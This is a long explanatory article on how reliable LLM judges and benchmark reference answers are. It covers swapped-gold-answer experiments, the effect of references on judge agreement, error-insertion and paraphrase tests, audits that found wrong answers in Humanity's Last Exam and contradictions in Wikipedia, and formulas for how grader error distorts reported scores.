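The right verdict here depends only on whether the reply agrees with the gold answer. The main measure is the difference between a judge's accuracy with the original gold answers and its accuracy with the swapped ones:

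gap = accuracy (original) − accuracy (swapped)

The gap would be zero for a judge that only compares the two texts, and 100 points for a judge that ignores the gold answer and grades perfectly for truth, because that judge would get every original pair right and every swapped pair wrong.

Lee and colleagues used about 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions (real Google searches), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA (facts that may change). For a random swap, they took another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as a person for a person. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable mistake, such as that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. People checked the swaps and the replies. The 13 judge models, from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, used OpenAI's grading prompt for SimpleQA.

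The table shows results for five of the judges on the science questions with random swaps. The last two columns give their mistakes with the swapped gold answers.

| Judge | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, swapped | False replies rejected despite matching | True replies accepted despite not matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 86% | 15% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 85% | 16% |
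| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 53% | 77% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 6% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1% | 8% |

GPT-4o's 49.8% comes from rejecting about 86% of all the replies, not from guessing. It presumably rejected the replies that matched the gold answer because they were false, and the true replies because they didn't match it. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to ignoring the gold answer and grading for truth.

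Most judges lost much less with plausible swaps. GPT-4o's gap on the science questions fell from 48.7 points to 22.0, and on the other three datasets it was between 8 and 13. Real mistakes in benchmarks, such as a misprinted date or one on which good sources disagree, are more like plausible swaps than random ones, such as naming Bing Russell as a character in *The Jungle Book*. The figures for random swaps therefore overstate how often a judge would override a gold answer that contains a real mistake.

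Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists as judges become more capable, and they call it a fundamental limitation of current judges. They support this by comparing models of different sizes. On Natural Questions with random swaps, the gap was 23.7 points for Qwen-3-4B and 28.9 for the larger Qwen-3-30B. But in the reasoning versions of the same two models, the larger model had the smaller gap, 7.2 points against 14.6. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the eight tests. Even its 8% in the last column is mostly unrelated to the swaps, since it also accepted 5% of the mismatched replies when the gold answer was right.

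A bigger model isn't necessarily better at grading by the reference as instructed, but the results for GPT-5 are hard to explain if the problem is a fundamental limitation. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the judges that Artificial Analysis and others now use are newer. The severe form of the problem is probably confined to older judges and to models that don't reason before they answer.

### Why judges override the gold answer

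Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to parametric knowledge and tested this in several ways, one of which was to replace people's names with either very famous or very obscure ones. For example, the gold answer for who played the Elephant Man became Dwayne Johnson, and the one for Ramkarpal Singh's father became Jeong Ji-u. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. A model may have learned a lot about Dwayne Johnson that conflicts with that gold answer, but nothing about Jeong Ji-u. The gaps were also smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

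Lee and colleagues also took questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original gold answer, and made the judge's answer the new gold answer. On Natural Questions, the gap almost disappeared. They take this as evidence that judges can follow a gold answer when it agrees with their prior knowledge.

In these questions, the *original* gold answer conflicts with the judge's own answer, yet the judges apparently followed it about as well as they followed their own. Disagreement alone is therefore not enough to make a judge override the gold answer. The judge probably also has to be fairly confident in its own answer, or the gold answer has to look absurd. This is reassuring for ordinary benchmarks, where the judge often can't answer a hard question and so has no strong reason to override the correct answer.

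Lee and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by changing GPT-4o's prompt. The table gives the gap in points for two of the datasets.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the gold answer, not outside knowledge | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Examples that include swapped answers | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
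| Reason before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reason several times and take a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

An explicit instruction helped with random swaps, but most of the gap remained. Asking for reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps and increased it for random ones, except on PopQA. To find out why, the researchers read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had given the right verdict with the standard prompt and the wrong one after reasoning. In all 50, it had rejected the gold answer based on its own knowledge. On a question about Mowgli's enemy, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked a reply wrong even though it matched the gold answer exactly.

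The wording of the prompt can also widen the gap. With the short prompt from Kamalloo and colleagues' 2023 study, GPT-4o's gap on the science questions with random swaps was 74.3 points. But these prompts were tested only on GPT-4o, one of the judges that the swaps affected most, and switching to GPT-5 reduced the gap far more than any of the prompts did.

### When overriding is a fault

Overriding the gold answers with the judge's own knowledge is a fault if the score is supposed to measure agreement with those answers. Two judges could then give the same replies different scores because their knowledge of the subject differs. A judge's knowledge can also be out of date. If an election has changed who holds an office since the judge was trained, the gold answer may be right and the judge wrong, in which case overriding makes the score less accurate as a measure of both agreement and correctness.

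GPT-4o's overriding of wrong reference answers wouldn't make it a better judge of truth, since it also rejected 85% of the true replies. With the swapped science answers, about 50% of its verdicts would be right if graded for truth, compared with about 65% of Qwen-2.5-72B's.

Even if a judge overrides the reference only when the reference is wrong, the score depends on the judge's own knowledge. Suppose a benchmark has the wrong opening date for both the Golden Gate Bridge and the obscure Harlow Street Bridge, and a chatbot gives the right date for each. The judge may mark the Golden Gate Bridge answer correct, but it lacks the information to do the same for the other. The chatbot then gets credit for a true answer only when the subject is famous, and the final score doesn't show how often that happened.

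*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges working from reference answers wrongly passed 5 of 624 replies and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match was therefore good evidence that a reply was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. The reference-based labels also marked 26 replies incorrect that the paper's annotators judged to be true. Judges with only the references gave these replies an average score of about 0.3 out of 1, and judges with retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. It may be better for a benchmark to accept replies that match the reference answer and look up evidence only for those that don't. Its developers would then also have a list of reference answers to recheck.

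### Right, wrong and missing references

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) varied the reference more widely. It used 160 business and finance questions, which financial professionals wrote with worked answers, and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test for chatbots. People marked 1,200 replies from six models as correct or incorrect. Five of those models also graded the replies with different references. The table gives GPT-4o's kappa with the human verdicts, split by whether GPT-4o had answered the question correctly itself.

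| Reference | GPT-4o had answered correctly | GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Human-written answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without a good reference, GPT-4o was nearly useless at grading answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. Using its own answers as references didn't help, because it got those questions wrong. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, agreed with people more when given human-written references (0.63) than GPT-4o did with no reference (0.47).

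Krumdick and colleagues also had people edit the references to reach a wrong conclusion in the same style. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with the original references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones. A reference taken from an unrelated question gave 0.50, so the judges seem to have ignored it. A subtly wrong reference lowered kappa more than an irrelevant one because the judges mostly followed it and failed correct replies.

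The researchers saw only one judge, GPT-4o, overrule a wrong reference. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o noted the mistake and passed a correct reply. Most of the other times a judge passed a reply when the reference was wrong, it did so by mistake, for example by claiming that the reply and the reference agreed when they didn't.

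Faulty references also occur outside experiments. Of the 40 MT-Bench questions, 15 came with a GPT-4 reference that was wrong or had faulty reasoning. One asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. The reference contains a sign error that leads to an area of 0 and the conclusion that there is no triangle.

The study exaggerates the value of the human-written references because the annotators could see them and had instructions to grade as if they were correct, even after finding an error. A judge given the same reference was bound to agree with the annotators more often, whether or not the reference was correct. Experts had checked the references carefully, so this effect probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

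In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) asked 755 questions about a type of solar cell, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices. They computed the answers from a database of 45,441 device records rather than using human verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 then graded 4,530 replies from six question-answering systems.

| What Claude Opus 5.5 saw besides the question and reply | Kappa | False pass rate | False fail rate |
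|---|---|---|---|
| The computed answer and the allowed margin of error | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Retrieved passages, and database queries where the system had used them | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Nothing else | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |

A judge from late 2026 therefore still needs the gold answer for questions like these. Passages barely helped, because eight excerpts from papers can't confirm a median over hundreds of devices. With the passages, the judge estimated the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, but only because its wrong passes and wrong fails cancelled out. These questions are an extreme case, though, because a web search couldn't settle them, whereas it could settle most of SimpleQA's.

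A correct reference can also do harm if it doesn't suit the task. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what judges saw while looking for errors. Judges made more false complaints about error-free text when the source was replaced with a plausible but wrong document of the same length than when they had no document. For news summaries, showing the judge a correct summary alongside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. Two good summaries can choose different facts, so the judge may have treated harmless differences as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

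### Adding errors to a correct answer

Altering the reply tests whether a grader notices mistakes and whether it gives lower scores when there are more of them. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, took 100 questions with paragraph-length gold answers from Natural Questions. A language model reworded each gold answer to make version A0. Software then picked out facts such as names and numbers, ranked them by importance and sorted them into four groups. It changed one more group in each version from A1 to A4, and about 80% of the facts in A4 were wrong.

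The gold answer to one question, "Who did the United States win its independence from?", is a paragraph about Independence Day. These are some of the changes.

| Version | Date of the Declaration | Independence Day is | Rule the colonies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | July 4, 1776 | a federal holiday | British |
| A1 | August 5, 1776 | a federal holiday | British |
| A2 | August 5, 1781 | a federal holiday | British |
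| A3 | August 5, 1781 | an unofficial event | British |
| A4 | August 5, 1781 | an unofficial event | Spanish |

A good grader's scores should fall from A0 to A4. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is −1 if the scores fall at every step. Six models that scored each reply directly had values from −0.70 to −0.86. The RAGAS package, which splits the reply and the gold answer into claims and compares them, reached −0.95 with GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.3 70B had a tau of −0.86 when it scored replies directly and −0.94 when it only split the text into claims and an entailment model compared them.

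Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that claim-based methods are more reliable than judges. But the test favors claim-based methods, because the versions differ in the number of wrong facts, which is what those methods count. The first four versions all answer the question correctly by saying that the colonies left British rule. A judge that graded mainly on whether the question was answered could reasonably give them similar scores. The researchers mention a similar problem with a question about who breaks a tie in the US Senate.

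The direct judges were also open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the experiments date from 2025. The results are a reason for caution about using small models to give a long answer a single score, but they don't show how well a current leading model would do.

Earlier tests found larger gaps. Gharsallah and colleagues describe a 2024 test called FBI, for which researchers made 2,400 altered answers. On average, judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time, though they did better when they had a reference answer. In GO FIGURE, from 2021, ROUGE sometimes gave a summary a higher score after researchers added more errors.

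### Changing the words but not the meaning

A grader could pass every test that adds errors to a text and still give lower scores for harmless changes in wording. Rewording experiments check for this by comparing scores for a text and a reworded version with the same meaning. Because only the wording differs, they can also test whether wording alone causes the bias against paraphrase that Godbole and Jia found in support checkers.

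*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) uses GPT-4o to make seven such changes to summaries of long documents. The changes include paraphrasing, simplifying the language, using a smaller vocabulary, shortening the summary, inserting text from the source, and turning statements into equivalent negative ones. A reliable grader should give every version about the same score.

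It is hard to make sure that an altered summary keeps its original meaning. The researchers used an entailment model to look for contradictions between the old and new summaries, and it found few for most kinds of change, with the exception of negation. If "the bridge opened in 1932" becomes "the bridge did not open in any year other than 1932", the meaning is the same, but an entailment model that reads one sentence at a time may report a contradiction. The researchers argue that these reports needn't indicate real errors, but people would have to check each statement against a long document to find out. Without that check, a low score for a negated summary could result from a mistake by either the grader or GPT-4o.

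According to Gharsallah and colleagues, Ramprasad and Wallace raised the scores from MiniCheck and similar checkers just by adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses". General language models used as judges were harder to manipulate. Gharsallah and colleagues ran no tests of this kind themselves, so a method that did well in their experiment might still be easy to manipulate.

### How closely inserted errors resemble real ones

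The experiment with added errors didn't test whether those errors resemble the mistakes a model makes when it answers a question. Gatti Pinheiro, one of the researchers, nevertheless writes in a blog post, also called *Can We Trust the Judges?*, that the method introduces mistakes "in a way that mimics real-world LLM failure modes". For 20 questions, two people compared the software's altered answers with an expert's, without knowing which was which. They had no clear preference in 82.5% of the 80 pairs with errors. This suggests that the software's errors are about as good as those an expert invents, but an expert's errors need not resemble a model's either. The two people also agreed with each other barely more than chance would produce, with a kappa of 0.11.

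The Independence Day example shows one likely difference between planted errors and a chatbot's own. Version A1 moves the Declaration to August 5 but still calls the holiday the Fourth of July and still has Congress voting for independence "two days earlier, on July 2". A careful reader could spot the error without a reference. A chatbot that had the date wrong would probably have written a more consistent paragraph.

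*DetailVerifyBench* (2026) compared how well models detect inserted and real errors in descriptions of pictures, where they had to mark the exact words that were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's F1 score was 0.64 on inserted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4's was 0.45 and 0.07. But the models' ranking was nearly the same on both kinds. If that also holds for text, inserted errors can help a developer choose between two graders, but would greatly overstate how many real mistakes either one catches. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of research on detecting unsupported and false statements, also warns that results on artificial errors don't necessarily carry over to real ones.

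Artificial errors have a better record as training material, as the MiniCheck models showed. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector only on errors that a language model had inserted into scientific peer reviews, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews. The detector found all 20 of the real errors that people had identified, but with so few cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as one in six. Its false alarm rate was 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, the detector wrongly flagged about 250 reviews, and only about one in 14 of the reviews it flagged contained a real error.

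## Audits that found wrong references: Humanity's Last Exam and Wikipedia

Real references contain enough errors that researchers can study them without planting any. In 2025, two groups used AI systems to look for such errors. FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, compared the gold answers of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam with published research. A team at Stanford looked for claims in Wikipedia that contradict each other.

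Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of expert-written questions from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Scale AI says the questions are aimed at "world-class expert levels" and have unambiguous answers. The first public version had 3,000 questions, and the May 2025 version had 2,500.

### Comparing gold answers with the literature

FutureHouse audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions without pictures, about 13% of Humanity's Last Exam. It used independent specialists and its agent Crow, which searches scientific papers for evidence. Ríos reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted around 30% of the gold answers and supported around 50%. The other 20% or so were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on how a reader interpreted the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's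 Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of contradicted answers at 29%.

One of the exam's questions asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The gold answer is oganesson, element 118, which physicists first made that year. They have only ever made a handful of atoms, and each decayed within about a millisecond, so there was no oganesson on Earth for almost all of 2002. Theorists also expect it to be solid at room temperature and more reactive than the other elements in its group, so it would be neither noble nor a gas. A chemist would more likely answer radon, the rarest naturally occurring noble gas. If HLE's judge follows its instructions, it marks that answer wrong.

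Whoever wrote the question could still defend oganesson as the answer to a trick question. An answer that conflicts with the literature is not necessarily false, because specialists sometimes know about unpublished results and published papers can be wrong. But the conflict is a problem either way for a benchmark that is supposed to have unambiguous answers.

### The organizers' own estimates

HLE's organizers revised their paper after the audit. In the revised paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the gold answers in the whole exam. For biology, chemistry and health they found 18%, well below FutureHouse's 29%. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

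The two figures for the life sciences measure different things, because FutureHouse counted gold answers that conflict with published papers, while the organizers counted those that experts disputed. Experts can be mistaken, as OpenAI found when it checked SimpleQA. Of the 56 answers from its third annotator that the judge marked wrong, only 28 were marked wrong because of a faulty question. Experts can also miss a wrong answer because they share the question writer's misconception. The true share of wrong answers could therefore be lower or higher than 18%. The organizers had more reason than FutureHouse to want a low figure, while FutureHouse had an interest in showing that its agent could find errors.

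Even the organizers' estimate is high, implying about 385 disputed answers among the exam's 2,500. That is more than the total number of questions FutureHouse audited, so most of the disputed answers must be outside the part FutureHouse audited.

### How choosing hard questions concentrates errors

The HLE organizers tested submitted questions on leading models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, and dropped those that the models got right. This keeps the exam difficult, but it also keeps questions with wrong gold answers. Suppose the models know that the Harlow Street Bridge opened in 1932. If a submitter gives that date as the gold answer, the organizers drop the question as too easy. If the submitter copies 1931 from the leaflet instead, the models are marked wrong and the question goes forward as a hard one.

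Let e be the share of submitted questions with a wrong gold answer, and let q be the chance that the models fail a question whose gold answer is right. If the models never happen to match a wrong gold answer, the share of wrong ones among the questions that survive is

e / (e + (1 − e)q)

Errors accumulate more as q gets smaller. Phan and colleagues recorded about 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000 stumped the models and went to human reviewers. The table shows what would have happened at three hypothetical error rates.

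| Wrong gold answers among the 70,000 | Number | Share of the 13,000 sent to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 5% |
| 3% | 2,100 | 16% |
| 5% | 3,500 | 27% |

An error rate of 3% among the submissions, which would be respectable for difficult questions, becomes 16% without any further mistakes. Nobody knows the real rate, so the resemblance to the audits' figures proves nothing, but the calculation shows that the question writers needn't have been careless for the audits to find so many errors. It probably overstates the effect somewhat, because some attempts may have been new versions of an earlier question, and models sometimes match a wrong gold answer, especially when they have learned the same mistake.

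The reviewers accepted fewer than one in four of the 13,000 questions, but this lowers the share of wrong answers only if they rejected questions with wrong answers more often than those with right ones. To bring that share from 16% back down to 3%, they would have had to keep about 27% of the questions with right answers and only 4% of those with wrong ones. That would be hard to do in about five minutes per question when the questions are at the limits of a field. The Decoder notes that the organizers didn't require a full check of accuracy.

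The same problem occurs to a lesser degree in other benchmarks that drop questions the models get right, including SimpleQA. Developers could reduce it and still keep their questions hard by checking the gold answers after the selection, when wrong answers are most common, instead of before it. They could also look first at questions on which several strong models independently give the same answer and are marked wrong.

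### Corrected versions of the exam

FutureHouse released Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks. Removing doubtful questions is quick, but it changes what the test measures. A question is more likely to remain if an agent can find papers that support its answer, so the remaining questions probably favor models that are good at searching the literature. Questions about obscure or unpublished results, which may be the hardest in the exam, are the most likely to be removed.

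Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, first validated questions and then tried to repair the faulty ones. They also classified the errors they found. They were concerned that faulty questions distort comparisons between models as well as lowering scores. For example, a model that shares a question writer's misconception can get a point that a more accurate model misses.

The most recent version is HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. The dataset is published under the name of the Center for AI Safety. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its Intelligence Index, a combined score for language models. The new set counts for 10% of that score. The company calls it "refined", which could mean anything from a full recheck of the answers to the removal of a few bad questions.

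Correcting the references should raise scores. Artificial Analysis lists a top score of 55.5%, from Claude Fable 5, on the 2,158 questions without pictures in the original exam. If 15.4% of the gold answers were wrong and the model never matched a wrong one, its accuracy on the questions with correct gold answers would be 55.5 / 84.6, or about 66%. The real figure is probably a little lower, since the model will have matched some wrong answers.

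Comparing scores on the old exam and HLE-Diamond can't confirm this estimate because, besides any corrections, the new set has a different mix of questions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists 272 questions with images, which the company had previously left out. Isolating the effect of the corrections would require grading a model's saved replies to the same questions twice, once against the old answers and once against the new ones.

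### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

Few benchmarks depend on experts the way HLE does. Many take their answers from Wikipedia, and FActScore uses it as the reference for every claim. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, measured how often Wikipedia contradicts itself.

They call a fact in a Wikipedia article inconsistent if some set of passages from anywhere in the encyclopedia refutes it. An ordinary grader can stop searching once it finds a passage that supports a claim, but a system looking for contradictions has to keep going.

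One of their examples concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman who received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia wrongly dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. As with the dates of Tim Fischer's appointment, a grader's verdict would depend on which passage it found.

The researchers built CLAIRE, a system in which a language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) alternates between searching Wikipedia and reasoning about the results for up to ten steps. The model can also check whether two similar names refer to the same thing, or get an explanation of a specialized term, such as the tie-break rules in tennis. It then scores the fact from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent, and the system shows the evidence to a person, who decides.

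Semnani and colleagues sampled 700 random facts from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them as inconsistent, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). Across the encyclopedia, that range would mean between 38 million and 122 million inconsistent facts.

The 3.3% is a minimum, because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. But a contradicted fact may still be true, since usually only one article is wrong when two give different dates. If half of the contradicted facts were false, the false ones would make up under 2% of all facts. Errors that no other article contradicts would add to that, and CLAIRE can't find them.

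Rates seem to differ by subject. Semnani and colleagues report 17.7% for history, 14.3% for society and social sciences, 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. All four are well above the overall 3.3%, so they were probably calculated on a different basis, and only their order is informative. It is plausible that history has the highest rate, since historical articles contain many dates and repeat them in many places.

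### From the encyclopedia to the question sets

A person who writes a benchmark question from Wikipedia usually reads one article. If another article disagrees, a well-informed model can be marked wrong for not matching the gold answer. Semnani and colleagues looked for such contradictions in AmbigQA, a set of questions whose answers are supposed to be unique within Wikipedia, and FEVEROUS, a set of claims labelled by whether Wikipedia supports them. They turned AmbigQA's questions and answers into statements and applied the same method. In AmbigQA, 4.0% (±1.1 points) of the answers conflicted with at least one other passage, as did 7.3% (±0.5 points) of the FEVEROUS claims labelled as supported.

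For the FEVEROUS claims, whether a label is right depends on which articles the checker reads. A support checker that receives the same article as the annotator should still output "supported", so the label is a fair test of it. A grader that searches all of Wikipedia might find the other article, output "refuted", and be marked wrong because it searched more thoroughly.

Many of the contradictions are small. To study them, the researchers collected 331 inconsistent facts in a dataset called WikiCollide.

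| Type of contradiction | Share |
|---|---|
| Numbers that differ by one | 23.0% |
| Numbers that differ by more | 31.7% |
| Logical contradictions | 17.5% |
| Different definitions of a term | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or the order of events | 7.9% |
| People, places or organizations | 6.0% |
| Categories and locations | 3.3% |

The numbers that differ by one are often years. A judge with a gold answer will fail an answer that is one year off just as surely as one that is a century off, even though it hardly matters to most readers whether a bridge opened in 1931 or 1932.

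WikiCollide also measures the concentration effect that the HLE figures only suggest. The researchers had GPT-4o split Wikipedia passages into 89,300 facts, then used an automatic filter to keep the 1,880 that seemed most likely to conflict with another article. When people compared these with the original passages, only 955 stated the passage's content faithfully. The other 925 make up about 1% of all the facts but 49% of the filtered ones. The filter probably discarded some garbled facts too, so the true starting rate was higher than 1%, but studies of claim splitting usually find errors in only a few percent of claims. The filter concentrated the errors because a fact that GPT-4o has garbled tends to contradict other articles, just as models tend to fail a question whose gold answer is wrong.

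### Why people had to confirm the results

Of the 44 facts that CLAIRE flagged in the random sample, people rejected 21. Without their checks, the estimate would have been 6.3%, nearly twice as high. CLAIRE often mixed up people or things with the same name. It also treated harmless differences as contradictions, such as when one article rounded a number, or when one gave a Japanese album's title as "DoriMusu 1" and another translated it as "Dreams 1". It sometimes compared facts about different periods, or confused what a person believed with what was true.

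On WikiCollide's test set, CLAIRE alone classified 69.3% of the facts correctly, compared with 59.0% for calling every fact consistent. The test is hard because the filter had already removed the facts that seemed unproblematic. GPT-4o is also far behind current models. A newer model would probably raise fewer false alarms, but it would have the same trouble with facts that are not stated correctly anywhere in Wikipedia.

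CLAIRE was more successful as a tool for people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent half an hour on one article with CLAIRE and half an hour on another without it, using any search engine or chatbot they liked. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. The researchers chose articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain on a typical article could differ. The editors may also have accepted some of CLAIRE's suggestions too readily because of anchoring. The people who labelled WikiCollide also saw CLAIRE's evidence, but CLAIRE gave them arguments for both conclusions, which should have reduced this risk.

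### Three ways a reference can fail

The errors in these audits have different causes, and each needs a different repair.

| Problem | Example | What an automated audit needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | The date in the Châtellerault table | A source with the right fact |
| Out of date | A boxer's record of wins and losses | A newer source, and the date to which the reference applies |
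| More than one defensible answer | The rarest noble gas in 2002 | Sources that disagree, and a person to decide whether both answers are acceptable |

An answer that was wrong from the start is the easiest to repair, if the auditor can find the right one. Crow can find it if somebody has published a paper on the subject, and CLAIRE can if another article has the correct fact. Both are much less useful for a small detail that appears in only one place. If only the leaflet gave the opening date of the Harlow Street Bridge, an audit would find nothing to contradict it.

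A program should be able to catch outdated references by searching for newer information every month. An audit that only compares a fixed copy of Wikipedia with an old paper will miss them, because neither source contains the new information. A careless audit can also flag a correct reference as outdated. If a question asks who led a company in 2019, the name of its current chief executive doesn't make the gold answer wrong. Lists of known errors go out of date too. WikiContradict, an earlier dataset, relied on warnings that Wikipedia's editors had attached to contradictory passages, and Semnani and colleagues found that editors had since resolved many of the contradictions.

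Questions with several defensible answers are the hardest to check automatically. Software can find two sources that disagree, but the disagreement looks much the same whether one source is wrong or the two use different definitions. In WikiCollide, 10.6% of the contradictions came from definitions, and about 20% of the answers that FutureHouse audited fell into its "nuanced" group. The question writer has to make such a question more precise, as SimpleQA's annotators had to, or accept both answers, because replacing one answer with the other wouldn't fix it.

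An automated audit is therefore best at finding references that conflict with other text, but a person still has to work out why they conflict.

### When the auditor and the models read the same sources

An auditing model can correct a reference only if it has better information than the person who wrote the reference. This is a particular concern when the auditor was trained on the same websites as the models under test, or searches them.

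An auditing model carries the same risk as a web-browsing grader that relies on the same inaccurate page as the model it grades. If Wikipedia and every travel blog wrongly date the Harlow Street Bridge to 1931, the auditing model will approve 1931 as a gold answer. CLAIRE would find no contradiction either, since Wikipedia gives the same wrong date throughout.

The opposite case does more damage. If a local historian wrote the question from the council's records, which have the right year, the gold answer is 1932. The auditing model flags that answer as contradicted by all the available sources, and a developer who trusts the audit changes it to 1931. The models' scores then rise, so the change looks like a successful correction.

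HLE is more exposed to this than most benchmarks, because its organizers asked specialists for questions that models couldn't answer. Some of them must have known things that aren't in the literature, or that contradict what most papers repeat. FutureHouse's independent experts give some protection, since a specialist can recognize an outdated consensus, but many specialists will have learned the subject from the same papers.

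Using a different company's model as the auditor may help with errors of reasoning, but less with errors in the sources, since all the large models have been trained on Wikipedia. Giving the auditor material that the other models haven't used is more useful. Semnani and colleagues recommend settling contradictions by checking the original sources, which for the bridge means the council's records. That is too slow for every question, but a developer could do it for the answers that the audit flagged and, as SAFE's developers could have done, for a random sample of those it approved.

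## How grader errors change a reported score, and how to correct it

A published score reflects both the model's mistakes and the grader's. If we measure how often the grader accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones, we can calculate how far the published score is from the true score.

Let t be the share of a system's answers that are really good, a the grader's false pass rate and r its false fail rate. The grader passes the good answers that it doesn't wrongly reject, plus the bad ones that it wrongly accepts, so the reported score is

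s = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

When Jacovi and colleagues tested judges for FACTS Grounding, GPT-4o with its chosen template had a false pass rate of 32.3% and a false fail rate of 17.2%. At those rates, a system with 90% of its answers grounded would score 0.9 × 0.828 + 0.1 × 0.323, or 77.8%. A system at 80% would score 72.7%, so a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 5.

The same formula can be written as s = a + t(1 − a − r). The reported difference between two systems is therefore their true difference multiplied by 1 − a − r, which is 0.506 for GPT-4o. This factor equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so a grader with 75% balanced accuracy halves every gap, and one with 50% gives every system the same score. The scores GPT-4o assigns can only range from 32% for a system that is never grounded to 83% for one that always is. They are too high for systems whose true rate is below about 65%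 and too low for systems above it.

Halving the gap also makes it harder to distinguish from chance. Detecting the difference between the 90% and 80% systems takes about six times as many answers with this judge as with a perfect one.

### When two systems swap places

If the grader errs at the same rates on every system, the gaps between scores shrink but the order stays the same, apart from chance. The order can change when the rates differ. Godbole and Jia found that checkers tend to reject supported claims that are heavily reworded. Suppose the 90% system rewords heavily and has 22% of its good answers rejected, while the 80% system copies and has 12% rejected. With the same false pass rate as before, the better system scores 73.4% and the worse one 76.9%. The average false fail rate is still 17%, so a validation study that pooled both systems' answers would show nothing unusual.

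Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a real case in which two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, had no answer key. It read each model's reasoning with the final letter removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
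| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Judge's false pass rate | 65% | 61% |
| Judge's false fail rate | 25% | 1% |
| Score from the judge | 69.9% | 82.6% |

Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better, but the judge scored it 12.7 points behind. The 95% confidence interval for that gap, −17.3 to −7.9, is entirely below zero, so the usual error bars would have made the wrong conclusion look certain. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also scored Gemma 3 lower, by 11.5 points, although both are Gemma models. Some of the 25% may not be grading mistakes, since a model can pick the right letter after weak reasoning. Judges with a gold answer make far fewer mistakes, so a reversal this large is less likely with them.

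### Rare errors and long answers

When errors are rare, most of the claims a grader flags can be false alarms. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's claims are wrong, and the grader has a false fail rate of 5% and a false pass rate of 20%. Out of 1,000 claims, the grader flags 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 49 of the 980 correct ones. The reported error rate is 6.5%, more than three times the true rate, and about a quarter of the flagged claims are real errors.

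This grader would also understate progress. If the developers halved the real error rate to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 6.5% to 5.75%. Even if the chatbot never made a mistake, the reported rate would be 5%.

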